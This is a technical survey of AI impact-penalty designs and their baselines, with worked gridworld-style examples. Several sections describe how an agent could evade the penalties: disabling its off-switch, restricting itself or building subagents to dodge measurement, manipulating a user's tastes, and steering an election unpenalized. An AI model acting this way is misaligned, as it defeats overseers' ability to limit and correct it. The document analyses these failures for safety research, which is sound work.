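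There seems to be no direct reply to these objections. Krakovna came closest in the May 2021 AXRP interview, though she didn't mention Lindner and colleagues. Filan asked how a designer could reward all the good consequences of a cure for cancer or the invention of the internet. An agent might find a way to meet the description of the task while making the result useless. Krakovna agreed that these consequences would be hard to specify and to separate from side effects. She suggested using information about human preferences, or restarting the baseline when the task is complete, but called this "a bit hacky" and said she didn't have a good answer. Neither suggestion deals with tasks that never finish. Restarting the baseline would remove both the need for a continuing reward and the new reason to avoid shutdown that comes with it, but it would also make any damage done so far part of the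 baseline. Krakovna said she wouldn't be surprised if a better impact measure used a kind of baseline that nobody had proposed yet, and she thought it possible that no good one exists.

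## When doing nothing is unsafe, undefined or unpredictable

Researchers designed the inaction baselines for gridworlds, where an agent can always stand still and a short simulation shows what would have happened if it had. But if a controller steering a car does nothing at a bend, the car leaves the road, so the baseline is a disaster. It may also be unclear what "doing nothing" means for a machine that is already moving, or what would follow from it.

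### Spilling coffee on a winding road

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should come from a policy that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. Doing nothing is such a policy for a cleaning robot, but for an agent driving on a highway it probably ends in a crash. They consider this problem especially serious for the stepwise inaction baseline, which restarts from the moving car at every step.

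Suppose an agent is driving along a winding road with an open cup of coffee in the car, and one noop at the next bend would send the car into a wall. The car and the coffee can be in three states: car whole and cup full, car whole and coffee spilled, or car crashed and coffee spilled. The agent can't undo a spill or a crash, so it can reach all three states from the first, two from the second and one from the third. The table gives the relative reachability deviations without discounting. The last column uses an inaction baseline that begins with the car parked in its garage.

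| At the bend, the agent | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, losses and gains | Inaction from the garage, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers smoothly | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Swerves and spills the coffee | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Does nothing and crashes | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the first column, the agent can spill the coffee without penalty because the coffee would have been lost in the crash anyway. The same is true of anything else in the car that a crash would destroy. The second column is worse because staying on the road keeps states reachable that the crash would have made unreachable, and a measure that counts gains penalizes the agent for this. The agent gets its largest penalty for driving well, and the penalty recurs at every bend.

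The garage baseline ranks the three actions correctly, but only if the agent's job starts in the garage. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving. A run of noops from that starting state also ends in a crash.

### What happens by default

A NeurIPS referee for the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues raised a milder version of this objection, arguing that an autonomous car that does nothing never gets anywhere and that inaction might be the worst possible choice in many settings. Krakovna and colleagues reply in the paper that the baseline policy represents what happens by default, and that they use it only to filter out events the agent didn't cause. They don't intend it to be safe or a good way of reaching a goal. A parked car can therefore serve as the default, and the task reward gives the agent its reason to drive.

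A commenter on Vika's post was still troubled that the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what clearly shouldn't, as with a pedestrian in the road. The commenter suggested that perhaps an impact measure should judge the default before using it. Vika answered that saying what should happen usually takes human input specific to each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. If nobody deploys the agent and somebody dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. She thought some of the commenter's unease came from the word "killing", which already assigns responsibility.

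This reply is convincing for a car that never leaves the garage, but much less so at the bend, because the agent drove the car there. Calling the crash a default treats the agent's own driving as part of the environment. The handover is a mixed case. The agent didn't set the car in motion, but if nobody had deployed it, the human would have kept driving and there would have been no crash. Comparing the outcome with a world without the agent therefore gives the right answer, while comparing it with an agent that takes the wheel and then issues noops doesn't. Marklund and colleagues can express this difference because they give the world without the agent its own transition probabilities.

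### Asleep, at home or as expected

People face the same choice of baseline when they judge one another's driving. Suppose a commuter wants to know how much other drivers affect her journey.

A driver who wants to judge how much other drivers affect her could compare each of them with a driver who falls asleep at the wheel, as the stepwise baseline does. The road would then fill with wrecks and she would be stuck behind them, so the other drivers have an enormous effect on her just by staying awake. She could instead imagine that the others had never left home, which is closer to the inaction baseline. The road would then be empty, so ordinary traffic counts as a large effect because it stops her from driving as fast as she likes. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, because a driver's life has no obvious equivalent to the first step of a training episode.

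A third option is to compare what the other drivers did with what the commuter expected them to do. Ordinary driving then has almost no effect, and a driver who falls asleep has a large one. This matches how people talk about impact better than either kind of inaction does. But the expected world is as imaginary as the other two, and the agent would have to learn a good deal about the commuter to construct it. She may also have more than one expectation, since people are often surprised by something while feeling that they should have seen it coming.

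A baseline that predicts what people will call impactful may still be a poor safeguard. If a household expects its clumsy robot to break a vase every week, breaking one this week doesn't depart from what they expect. For penalizing an agent that starts work at a definite time, the car-in-the-garage baseline seems the best of the three.

### When every action changes the weather

In a chaotic system, small disturbances grow until they affect everything. A robot that rolls across a yard today moves some air, and months later it rains on different days than it would have otherwise. The robot hasn't made the climate wetter, but both inaction baselines compare the actual state with one particular predicted state, and those two states differ.

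Lindner and colleagues call the result an inaction incentive. The agent does nothing unless the designer lowers the weight of the penalty, and by the time the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for carrying a parcel across the yard. There is a vase in the way, and going round it loses the robot 1 point. The deviation is the number of features that differ from the inaction baseline, and the features are the vase and whether it rains on each of 100 days next year. Rain falls on 30 per cent of days. Once the robot has moved, next year's weather is unrelated to the weather in the baseline, so any given day differs with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. On average, 42 days differ. If the robot incurs the penalty once, its expected totals are:

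| | Predictable weather | Chaotic weather |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the vase | 9 | 9 − 42β |
| Knock the vase over | 10 − β | 10 − 43β |

With predictable weather, any weight β above 1 protects the vase. With chaotic weather, no value of β gets the parcel delivered with the vase intact, because the robot stays put unless β is below about 0.23, and below that it knocks the vase over.

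With fewer chaotic features, a usable range exists but can be easy to miss. If the measure includes only 14 days, the robot behaves well for β between 1 and about 1.5. A cautious designer might start with β at 7 and keep halving it until the robot does its job. The robot would stand still at 7, 3.5 and 1.75, then break the vase at 0.875. Lindner and colleagues warn that this common way of tuning the weight can jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

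They add that chaos matters most when ordinary actions set it off. If only a rare action such as firing a weapon has unpredictable consequences, a penalty that discourages it barely reduces the agent's usefulness. But if any movement can change the weather, the penalty interferes with every task.

### Broad features and advance odds

Armstrong and Levinstein think the fundamental difficulty for any low-impact AI is that a world in which it starts differs physically from every world in which it doesn't, down to the arrangement of particles, and these differences compound. An impact measure has to ignore differences nobody minds, such as a president's atoms being slightly to the left of where they would have been, and still detect an AI taking over the world.

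The first part of their answer is coarse-graining. The designer picks a long list of broad variables and treats two worlds as the same if all the variables have the same values. Their suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values in world w, and X is again the event that the AI starts, one possible penalty is

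R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, so that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. The definitions can also be rough, so a share price could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the list has to stop it from gaining that control.

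The maximum in the formula can understate the AI's impact when the list is long. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells if the AI is off, and into any of a different million if it is on. The two cases share no cells, but the largest difference in probability for any single cell is one in a million. Adding up all the differences and halving the total gives 1, the highest possible score. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, and with billions of variables the designer would probably need one.

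Broad variables account for the atoms but not the rain. To handle the rain, Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities fixed in advance. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He votes for Alice partly because he had apricots, and she wins by that one vote. If he had eaten biscuits, he would have voted for Bob. The breakfast had a huge effect, but they don't think it should count as high impact, since many small things could have swung such a close election. If the AI could not have foreseen the result, the odds were the same whatever it served, and the penalty is zero. Likewise, the chance of rain in the yard on a given day is 30 per cent whether or not the robot moves. Knocking over the vase does incur a penalty, because it changes the vase's chance of surviving from 1 to 0.

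Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest two measures that don't require comparing matching cells. The first is how much it helps to know that the AI started. If this fact makes little difference to the expected value of a wide range of goals, and stands out no more than other facts about the world, the AI's impact is low. The second is how hard the AI would be to detect later. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had very little impact. To quantify this, they imagine an ideal observer who receives random pieces of data about the world, perhaps from 50 years later. They measure the share of the data the observer needs before it becomes, on average, ten times as probable under one hypothesis (that the AI started, or that it didn't) as under the other. As defined, this share rises as the impact falls, so a designer would have to reverse it before using it as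 a penalty.

### The trouble with a good forecaster

Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limits make their method easier to apply. When the AI can't predict a chaotic variable, the probabilities it assigns with and without itself stay close together. A better forecaster loses this advantage. If the AI can work out that serving apricots for breakfast will elect Alice and serving biscuits will elect Bob, Alice's probability of winning is 1 with apricots and 0 with biscuits, so the choice of breakfast has a high impact. The AI could then keep its penalty low by deliberately serving whichever breakfast elects the candidate who would have won without it.

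Lindner and colleagues therefore expect the inaction incentive to grow as agents get better at prediction. They don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, because an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them. They also don't think that using broad features is enough, because the world's chaos still affects broad features such as the weather. An advanced AI might perform better by changing its own description of the world, and the designer would then no longer control how fine the features are.

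Their own suggestion builds on the comparison of probabilities. Let A be the actions the agent took and B the actions of the baseline policy. The penalty would measure the difference between p(sₜ | A) and p(sₜ | B), with both probabilities averaged over every disturbance that didn't come from the agent. A passing bird can alter a chaotic system like the weather as much as a passing robot can, so after averaging over all the birds that might pass, next year's weather looks the same under A and B, even to an agent with an excellent model of the physics. In 2021 they knew of no impact measure that used this idea.

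Averaging over those disturbances works well as long as the agent is uncertain about them. If the agent can observe them, it can use what the averaging leaves out to steer events without being penalized. For example, an AI that had studied the voter and the state of the race could serve apricots in order to elect Alice. The averaged probabilities would still give her an even chance under either breakfast, so the AI would incur no penalty for deciding the election. A penalty based on everything the agent knows would count that effect, but it would also make a good forecaster's ordinary actions appear to have an enormous impact.

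### Replacements for the noop

A noop can also be hard to define. For a car, it could mean, for example, letting go of the wheel, holding it at its last angle or cutting the power, and at a bend these would take the car to different places. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the effect of a noop from the agent's own experience. Where the agent hadn't yet tried one, they assumed that the state would stay the same. On their gridworlds, this gave results similar to those of an exact model. Under the same assumption, though, a car moving through a bend would stay where it is. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy to future work.

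An engineer might make the noop safe by building a car that brakes gently whenever its controller sends no command. That helps on an empty road but could cause a pile-up on a busy one. Other proposals replace the noop with a different policy.

**An expert's safe policy.** Lindner and colleagues suggest that an expert could write a policy known to be safe, such as slowing down, keeping to the lane and pulling over. At the bend, the baseline would then contain an undamaged car and a full cup, so spilling the coffee would give a deviation of 0.33 even with the stepwise comparison. The earlier proof about interference in deterministic worlds holds for any baseline policy, including this one. But writing such a policy takes time and isn't always possible. They say researchers must solve this problem before anyone can use impact penalties for continuous control. An expert's policy also contains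 a judgement about what should happen, which Vika wanted to keep out of the baseline.

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the noop in every state. This policy would represent what normally happens, and the agent could be seen as improving on it. The designer has to decide how simple to make the policy, because its failures become part of the baseline. If it can follow a lane but can't recognize a pedestrian, the baseline at a crossing includes a collision, and the agent isn't penalized for causing one.

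The agent could compare its action with handing control to a person. This requires a model of what the person would do, and a person who is able to do it. A passenger reading a book can't take over in the middle of a bend, so the baseline would still include the crash. Lindner and colleagues propose a less demanding role for people, in which the agent asks the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. That would suit an agent deciding whether to drain a marsh, but a car at a bend has no time to ask.

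The agent could also compare the next state with its present state, which doesn't require predicting what would happen if it did nothing. The commenter on Vika's post suggested this for the car approaching a pedestrian at a red light, since killing someone changes the present state far more than braking does. It also works in the coffee example. Just before the bend, the car is whole and the cup is full, so the deviations are 0 for steering smoothly, 0.33 for spilling the coffee and 0.67 for crashing.

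Turner liked this baseline and often came back to it, even though it gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In his off-switch example, accepting shutdown gives a deviation of 250 from the present state and disabling the switch gives 0, the reverse of the figures with inaction rollouts. Using the present state as the baseline also gives the agent a reason to interfere again. In the room with the counter, each tick puts one more of the ten numbers out of reach, so the agent is penalized 0.1 per tick unless it stops the counter.

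| In place of the noop | What the designer or agent has to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's safe policy | What is safe in every state the agent may reach | Nobody may be able to write it |
| Simple policy | Which mistakes the policy can safely make | Its blind spots excuse damage |
| Handing over to a human | What the person would do, and how quickly | The person may be unable to take over |
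| What people expect | The expectations of the people affected | Expected damage counts as no impact |
| Present state | Only the state before the action | The agent resists shutdown and stops outside changes |

The options in the first four rows avoid a bad default but require more knowledge about people or the environment. Using the present state as the baseline doesn't require this extra knowledge, but it can't separate the agent's effects from anyone else's.

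### Preferences that change by themselves

A person's preferences can also change without the agent, and they are much harder to observe than a vase. Suppose a music service recommends songs to a listener who wants a fifth of her listening to be jazz. Without the service, her taste would drift steadily over a year until she wanted half of it to be jazz, and then stay there. The designer penalizes the service according to how far her taste is from a baseline. At the end of the year, the deviations are:

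| The service | Share of jazz she wants | From the starting state | From the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her taste to drift | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Keeps her taste as it was | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pushes her towards jazz | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The starting-state baseline gives the service a reason to stop her from changing, as it gave another agent a reason to take the sushi. Under the inaction baseline, her drift to 0.5 is considered natural, and only the difference from it counts as impact.

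Suppose the service has already pushed her to 0.9. Like the agent that drained the marsh, it then has a reason under the inaction baseline to reverse its work, by manipulating her again to bring her back to 0.5. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, it has a reason to leave her at 0.9. Neither baseline accounts for which taste she would choose if she knew what had happened.

The natural course also depends on what "nothing" means for a music service. It could be an empty screen, songs in random order or a list sorted by release date. Suppose that with an empty screen she would go back to the radio and end the year at 0.3, while random songs would take her to 0.5. A service that leaves her at 0.5 has a deviation of either 0.2 or 0, depending on which option the designer counts as doing nothing, a choice that has little to do with her. The designer can't check either prediction by watching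 her, since she is already using the service. Other listeners may not be a reliable guide if their services have been shaping their tastes.

Marklund and colleagues assume that human activity keeps changing the world when nobody deploys the agent, and they expect this activity to move the world towards states that people want. But they score the whole course of events with one fixed reward function, so their model doesn't allow preferences to change. This matters for the listener, because a December full of jazz is a loss by her January taste but a gain by her December taste.

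A designer can also build the natural course into the task reward. The service would be rewarded for songs that suit the taste she would have had without it, so it would gain nothing by making her easier to please. This removes the motive for manipulation without any penalty, though the songs may still change her taste unintentionally. The method relies on the same estimate of the natural course and assumes that this course is worth following. If the service sold bets instead of songs, and she would have drifted into compulsive gambling on her own, a penalty based on the inaction baseline would apply to steering her away from it, as it would to any other departure.

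## Subagents and plans that change over time

The baselines described so far are defined on the assumption that the agent stays as its designer made it and that everything else is part of the environment. A capable agent could make this assumption false by limiting what it can do later or by building a second agent to do its work. Stuart Armstrong examined both possibilities in 2020. His theoretical arguments follow from the definition of the penalty, and he illustrates them with imagined gridworlds, not trained agents.

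### Tying one's own hands

An agent is time-inconsistent if it will later want to abandon the plan it now thinks best. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima use the term for people who end up acting differently from how they planned. Suppose a woman values any delayed payment at half its amount. A month ahead, £100 on the 30th is worth £50 to her and £110 on the 31st is worth £55, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th comes, the £100 is worth its full amount and the £110 is still worth £55, so she takes the £100. If she foresaw this, she might pay somebody beforehand to withdraw the earlier offer.

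A constant discount factor γ prevents such reversals because, as *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) explains, it keeps a decision maker's ranking of policies the same as time passes. An agent with a constant γ should have no reason to give up anything to restrict its own later choices. Armstrong argued that an impact penalty can give it a reason to do so, under both the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline.

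Here is a small case. An agent has to walk to a goal worth 5 points, and there is a lever near its route. The only auxiliary reward function gives 10 points the first time any robot touches the lever. With γ = 0.9, the attainable utility of a state n steps from the lever is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. The agent starts four steps from the lever, and nothing moves unless the agent does, so both baselines leave it there with an attainable utility of 6.56. With β = 1, the walk gives these penalties:

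| Step | Distance from the lever | Attainable utility | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7.29 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.10 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.29 | 0.73 |
| 4 (goal) | 4 | 6.56 | 0 |

The penalties add up to 3 points, which leaves the agent with 2.

Now suppose the agent can first put a lock on its own hand. The lock takes four steps to open, and the agent can open it while walking. With the lock on, the agent always needs at least four steps to touch the lever, so its attainable utility stays at 6.56 for the whole walk and the penalty is zero. If fitting the lock takes 0.1 points off its score, the agent finishes with 4.9 points instead of 2. It takes the same route as before, and the lock only prevents it from doing something it wasn't going to do.

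Turner commented that the stepwise baseline can produce the same behaviour. In this example, the penalties for changes in the agent's distance from the lever would total about 3.1 points, and the lock would again let the agent avoid all of them. He thought this was sometimes good, because an agent that gains one narrow ability and gives up the rest is safer than one that becomes more powerful in general.

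The incentive comes from the deviation measure, which depends on what the agent could achieve if it acted as well as possible, so restricting the agent's actions changes the measurement. If the designer measured only the position of the lever, locking the hand would make no difference. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* rejects the idea that the stepwise baseline causes the incentive by starting afresh at every step.

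"Time-inconsistent" may not be the right name. Unlike the woman with the £100, the agent with the lock doesn't need protection from its later self. The same post also includes the caveat that the label depends on how the designer describes the world. If "hand locked" is part of the state, the agent still locks its hand, but it does so to move to a state with a lower penalty, as any consistent agent would.

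A reader of the post suggested that an evaluator outside the agent could calculate the penalty as if the agent were unrestricted. This would work for the lock on the agent's hand. But the evaluator would still have to account for a lock on a door, so the designer would have to decide in advance which restrictions belong to the agent and which to the world.

### Building a helper and standing still

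An agent can give up an ability and still have a subagent use it. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) treats subagents as an especially clear case of an agent restricting its own future actions, because building one gives the agent very fine control over the restrictions.

The stepwise baseline is the most vulnerable to subagents. Suppose the agent assembles a second robot, switches it on and then takes only noops. Since this baseline never penalizes a noop in a deterministic world, the penalty is zero at every later step, whatever the subagent does. If the subagent smashes a vase, the vase also breaks in the baseline, just as it did at the end of the conveyor belt. The subagent's only restriction is that it must leave the first agent able to do nothing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that no deviation measure can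 help, since the two states it compares are identical.

A one-step comparison of attainable utility may also miss the steps on which the agent builds the subagent and switches it on. The agent can program the subagent to stand still at first, for long enough that the agent could still walk to the lever unhindered. The agent's attainable utility just after it switches the subagent on is then the same as it would have been without the subagent. Once the delay is over, the subagent can act freely.

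### Penalties tied to one agent

Armstrong calls a penalty indexical if it refers to one particular agent, as the word "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The stepwise baseline refers to a particular agent because it removes only that agent's last action. Attainable utility and reachability do too, because they measure what that agent could achieve or reach.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed tracking lists of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and their measure is now known as "twenty billion questions". A change in any of these variables counts no matter who causes it. The inaction baseline doesn't depend on who acted either, so the two together count a subagent's effects as fully as the agent's own.

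With the inaction baseline and attainable utility, the result depends on whether the measure counts gains or losses. In the lever example, if the first agent stays where it is while a subagent walks to the goal, the subagent comes within two steps of the lever. The first agent is still four steps away, so its attainable utility is still 6.56 and there is no penalty. The agent avoids the penalty only if it gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey an order to touch the lever, the agent could have the lever touched in two steps, so its attainable utility would rise to 8.1 and it would be penalized.

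The rule still constrains the subagent, but much more weakly. If the subagent were about to touch the lever, the first agent could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting, and would incur a penalty for that. The designer wanted an agent that couldn't easily reach the lever, but the subagent can reach it easily and only refrains from touching it.

Losses are harder to hide. If the agent gives its own wheels to the subagent, it can no longer reach the lever and incurs a penalty for the whole 6.56 points. It can avoid this by keeping a subagent that obeys orders, but then the two of them together still have the ability that the designer wanted to preserve. The results for the main combinations are:

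| What the designer measures | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Broad features of the world | Subagent escapes | Penalty still works |
| The agent's loss of abilities | Subagent escapes | Penalty still works |
| The agent's gain of abilities | Subagent escapes | Subagent mostly escapes |

A measure that counts both gains and losses leaves the agent less room to get around it. The agent would need a subagent that obeys an order to touch the lever but always takes exactly four steps to do so. Armstrong thinks a clever agent could satisfy even long lists of such conditions. In his extreme case, the agent is sealed inside its own subagent. The subagent has promised to obey certain orders, but the agent will never give them, so the two together are the original agent with fewer restrictions.

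He concludes that subagents weaken attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit an agent's power, more than relative reachability, which tries to preserve its options. Naiff and Goel are less confident in relative reachability. An agent that has used a subagent to become powerful can cause large changes and still keep every state within reach, so the penalty for lost options restrains it less and less.

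### Paying for the subagent in advance

Krakovna replied in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts misses every delayed effect, with or without a subagent, so the version with rollouts is the fair one to test. If the subagent will break ten vases, the vases break only in the rollout that includes the subagent, so the agent incurs the penalty for them when it creates the subagent.

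This depends on the auxiliary rewards. Krakovna accepted that an agent could build a subagent without penalty if the subagent achieved none of them, but thought the designer could prevent this by adding a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent's creation. If the world stays as it is without a subagent, only the rollout with the subagent earns that reward. Armstrong objected that the designer would first have to define a subagent, a problem he suspects nobody can solve. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to identify the starting state.

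That answer works in a static world. But if the world contains even a ticking clock, it leaves its starting state without anyone acting, so both rollouts earn the reward and the difference between them shrinks or disappears. Krakovna's condition that doing nothing must not achieve the auxiliary reward rules out this reward in any environment that changes by itself. The designer would need other rewards that the subagent affects and the clock doesn't.

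Armstrong also pointed out, and Krakovna agreed, that rollouts in effect let the agent replace the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when it creates the subagent. After that, the agent takes only noops and incurs no further penalties, so the only comparison that matters is between the whole future with the subagent and the whole future without it.

The agent may gain from the exchange. In the winding road example, suppose the stepwise penalty with rollouts takes 0.5 points from the agent at each of ten bends, because steering keeps the car from crashing. The agent then loses 5 points by driving to the end. If it instead builds a driver while the car is still in the garage, the baseline is a parked car, which is also undamaged. If the agent loses 1 point for building the driver, it ends up 4 points better off. Krakovna saw this as a general fault in rollouts that researchers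 need to fix. Nothing bad happens in this example, since the subagent drives safely and the penalties at the bends were unreasonable to begin with, but the agent now chooses which baseline applies to it.

### Cheaper than any useful action

In his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argued that the penalty for creating a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for the alternatives, so showing that a penalty exists isn't enough. Doing nothing forever will always have a lower penalty, but the designer wants the agent to do something and will set the penalty's weight accordingly. A subagent can control the auxiliary rewards much more precisely than an ordinary action can, so creating one may bring a lower penalty than any safe and useful action.

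Suppose the task is worth 10 points, the agent's own safe way of doing it has a deviation of 4, and a subagent that holds most of the auxiliary rewards steady has a deviation of 2.

| Weight β | Do nothing | Do the task safely | Build the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | −14 | −2 |

No value of the weight β makes the safe method the best choice. As the designer raises β, the agent gives up the safe method before it gives up the subagent. Krakovna agreed that the comparison with other actions matters, but maintained that the penalty for creating a subagent would reflect whatever impact the subagent has in the rollouts. Both can be right, because the penalty covers only effects on the things the designer chose to measure, and the subagent can limit those effects while disregarding its effects on everything else. How much unpenalized impact this allows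 in practice is an empirical question that the exchange didn't resolve.

Rollouts can also fail if the designer replaces the noop in only part of the calculation. The agent could program its subagent to preserve the auxiliary rewards while the agent follows the rollout policy, and to act freely otherwise. Suppose the rollouts assume that the agent pulls over and brakes, while the one-step comparison still uses a noop. The agent creates the subagent and then does nothing. The subagent preserves the auxiliary rewards in every rollout, but in reality it acts freely because the agent hasn't pulled over. If both parts of the calculation use noops, this trick fails because the subagent can't distinguish the rollouts from reality. Armstrong therefore recommends using the same policy in both parts, including when the designer replaces the noop with something safer.

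### Where the agent ends

Every inaction baseline depends on a division between what the agent does and what the world does. The designer sets this division once, counting only the machine that receives the penalty as the agent. If that machine builds a subagent, the subagent's actions count as part of the world, so the agent isn't penalized for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the standard model, in which the division is fixed. That model is a poor fit for a robot that can build another robot from parts in the room.

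Counting subagents as part of the agent requires a way to recognize them. Armstrong asks what distinguishes a subagent from a boulder that the agent has set rolling past the lever. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. A simple machine programmed to go straight can't turn either, so measuring what it "could" do is no easier than it is for the boulder.

A commenter on the same post considered dropping the noop term from the attainable utility penalty, so that any rise in what the agent could achieve would count against it. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, which is clinginess again. The commenter concluded that the penalty can't distinguish humans from subagents, and compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends partly on his age. Another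 commenter called responsibility a red herring and thought simple measures already scaled well to complex environments. This doesn't answer Armstrong's examples, though it may be true of agents that build nothing.

Naiff and Goel note that the agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building something to do it. This is the "dirty work" problem from Turner's essay on clinginess.

More recent work mostly takes other approaches. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which is about agents that accept correction from people, calls subagents, successors and anything they create in turn "secondary agents". It penalizes an agent for creating secondary agents that don't pass this acceptance on. The analysis assumes a known set of actions that create secondary agents, though Armstrong doubts anyone can identify such a set. For a software agent, the assumption may be reasonable for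 some actions, such as a command that starts another copy of the program, but it is much less reasonable for an email that persuades someone to run one.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives low impact a smaller role. An extension of attainable utility preservation is one of five separate objectives, which also include deference to people and keeping the off-switch accessible. Strict gaps between the objectives' weights set their order of priority. An agent that evaded the impact term would still have to satisfy the other objectives.

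*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also builds on attainable utility preservation. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. A scoring function needn't refer to what one agent could do, so a designer could choose one that also counts a subagent's effects. Adjusting the weight alone wouldn't solve a case like the one in the table above, where the subagent scores better than the safe method at every weight.

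## Asking whether the outcome is worse, not only different

None of the penalties described so far depends on whether the baseline is good. Suppose a robot is carrying parcels through a warehouse when a fire starts in a storeroom, which will burn down if the robot does nothing. Both inaction baselines include the fire, so the robot incurs no penalty for driving past it, but a deviation measure that counts every difference penalizes the robot for putting it out. The starting-state baseline does better only because the storeroom was intact when the robot arrived. If the roof had already been leaking, that baseline would penalize the robot for mending it.

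### Why distance is not enough

Lindner and colleagues argue that an impact penalty needs some notion of value, because effects of the same size can be good, bad or neither. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the plant's output. It can choose among many reactions that produce different waste. The designer penalizes the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant.

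Suppose a day's production is worth 10 points. One reaction releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and another releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of β points per tonne released, the toxic reaction earns 10 − 2β and the oxygen reaction earns 10 − 5β. The system prefers the toxic reaction at every positive β, and above β = 5 it shuts the plant down.

The same penalty would discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a way to do so at no cost. Lindner and colleagues concede that such lucky discoveries may be rare. They also attribute part of the problem with chaotic environments to the penalty's failure to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For example, a robot's movements might change which days are rainy or set off a hurricane, but people would object only to the hurricane.

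Attainable utility can include values, since the designer can choose auxiliary reward functions that reflect what people care about. But those functions would have to approximate people's preferences in every state the system might reach, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to specify them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state in relative reachability by how much people value being able to reach it, and learning the weights from human feedback. Losing a clean river would then count for more than losing an arrangement of furniture, but only because people had supplied that judgement.

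### Counting losses or counting all change

A designer might hope to avoid these judgements by penalizing losses and ignoring gains. Krakovna and colleagues treat this choice as separate from the choice of measure, since relative reachability and attainable utility can each be used to penalize losses alone or both losses and gains.

Suppose the warehouse's owners have also begun to shut the robot down, and it will be off by evening unless it disables its off-switch. The designer uses two auxiliary reward functions. One gives 1 point for each step the storeroom is standing, and the other gives 1 point for each step the robot is on. With γ = 0.9, each has a value of 10 if its condition lasts forever and 0 if the condition has ended for good. Under the inaction baseline, the storeroom has burnt down and the robot is off by evening, so both values are 0.

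| What the robot has done | Value of "storeroom standing" | Value of "robot on" | Penalty, losses only | Penalty, all change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put out the fire | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Disabled its off-switch | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

As in the earlier off-switch example, a penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage the robot from disabling the switch, because staying on counts as a gain. Krakovna and colleagues also saw this pattern in a gridworld. A penalty that counts all change does discourage disabling the switch, but it penalizes the robot equally for saving the storeroom.

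The designer could penalize gains only under the "robot on" function. The robot would then be free to put out the fire but not to escape shutdown. This works because the designer has decided which gain is bad. The designer also has to decide which losses are bad, since some are welcome. Defusing a bomb, for example, makes every state in which it has exploded unreachable.

### Harm relative to a default action

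Moral philosophers have long tried to define harm by comparing how good outcomes are. On the most widely accepted view, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that a machine learning system could use. They compare the action with a default action that the designer chooses to suit the question, such as giving a placebo instead of a drug.

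Suppose the agent took action a and the outcome was y. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) · max(U(y\*) − U(y), 0)

where the sum covers every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced for the same person, and U is how good an outcome is for that person. The formula has the same "max" as relative reachability, but it compares how well off someone is, not what the agent can still reach. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

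Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, so half of the rest survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, the expected values are:

| | Chance of survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
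|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The harm of 0.1 comes from allergic patients who would have recovered untreated (0.2 × 0.5). For each treatment, benefit minus harm equals the gain in survival, 0.3, so an agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either. If the designer subtracts λ times the harm from the utility, the agent chooses treatment 1 for any positive λ.

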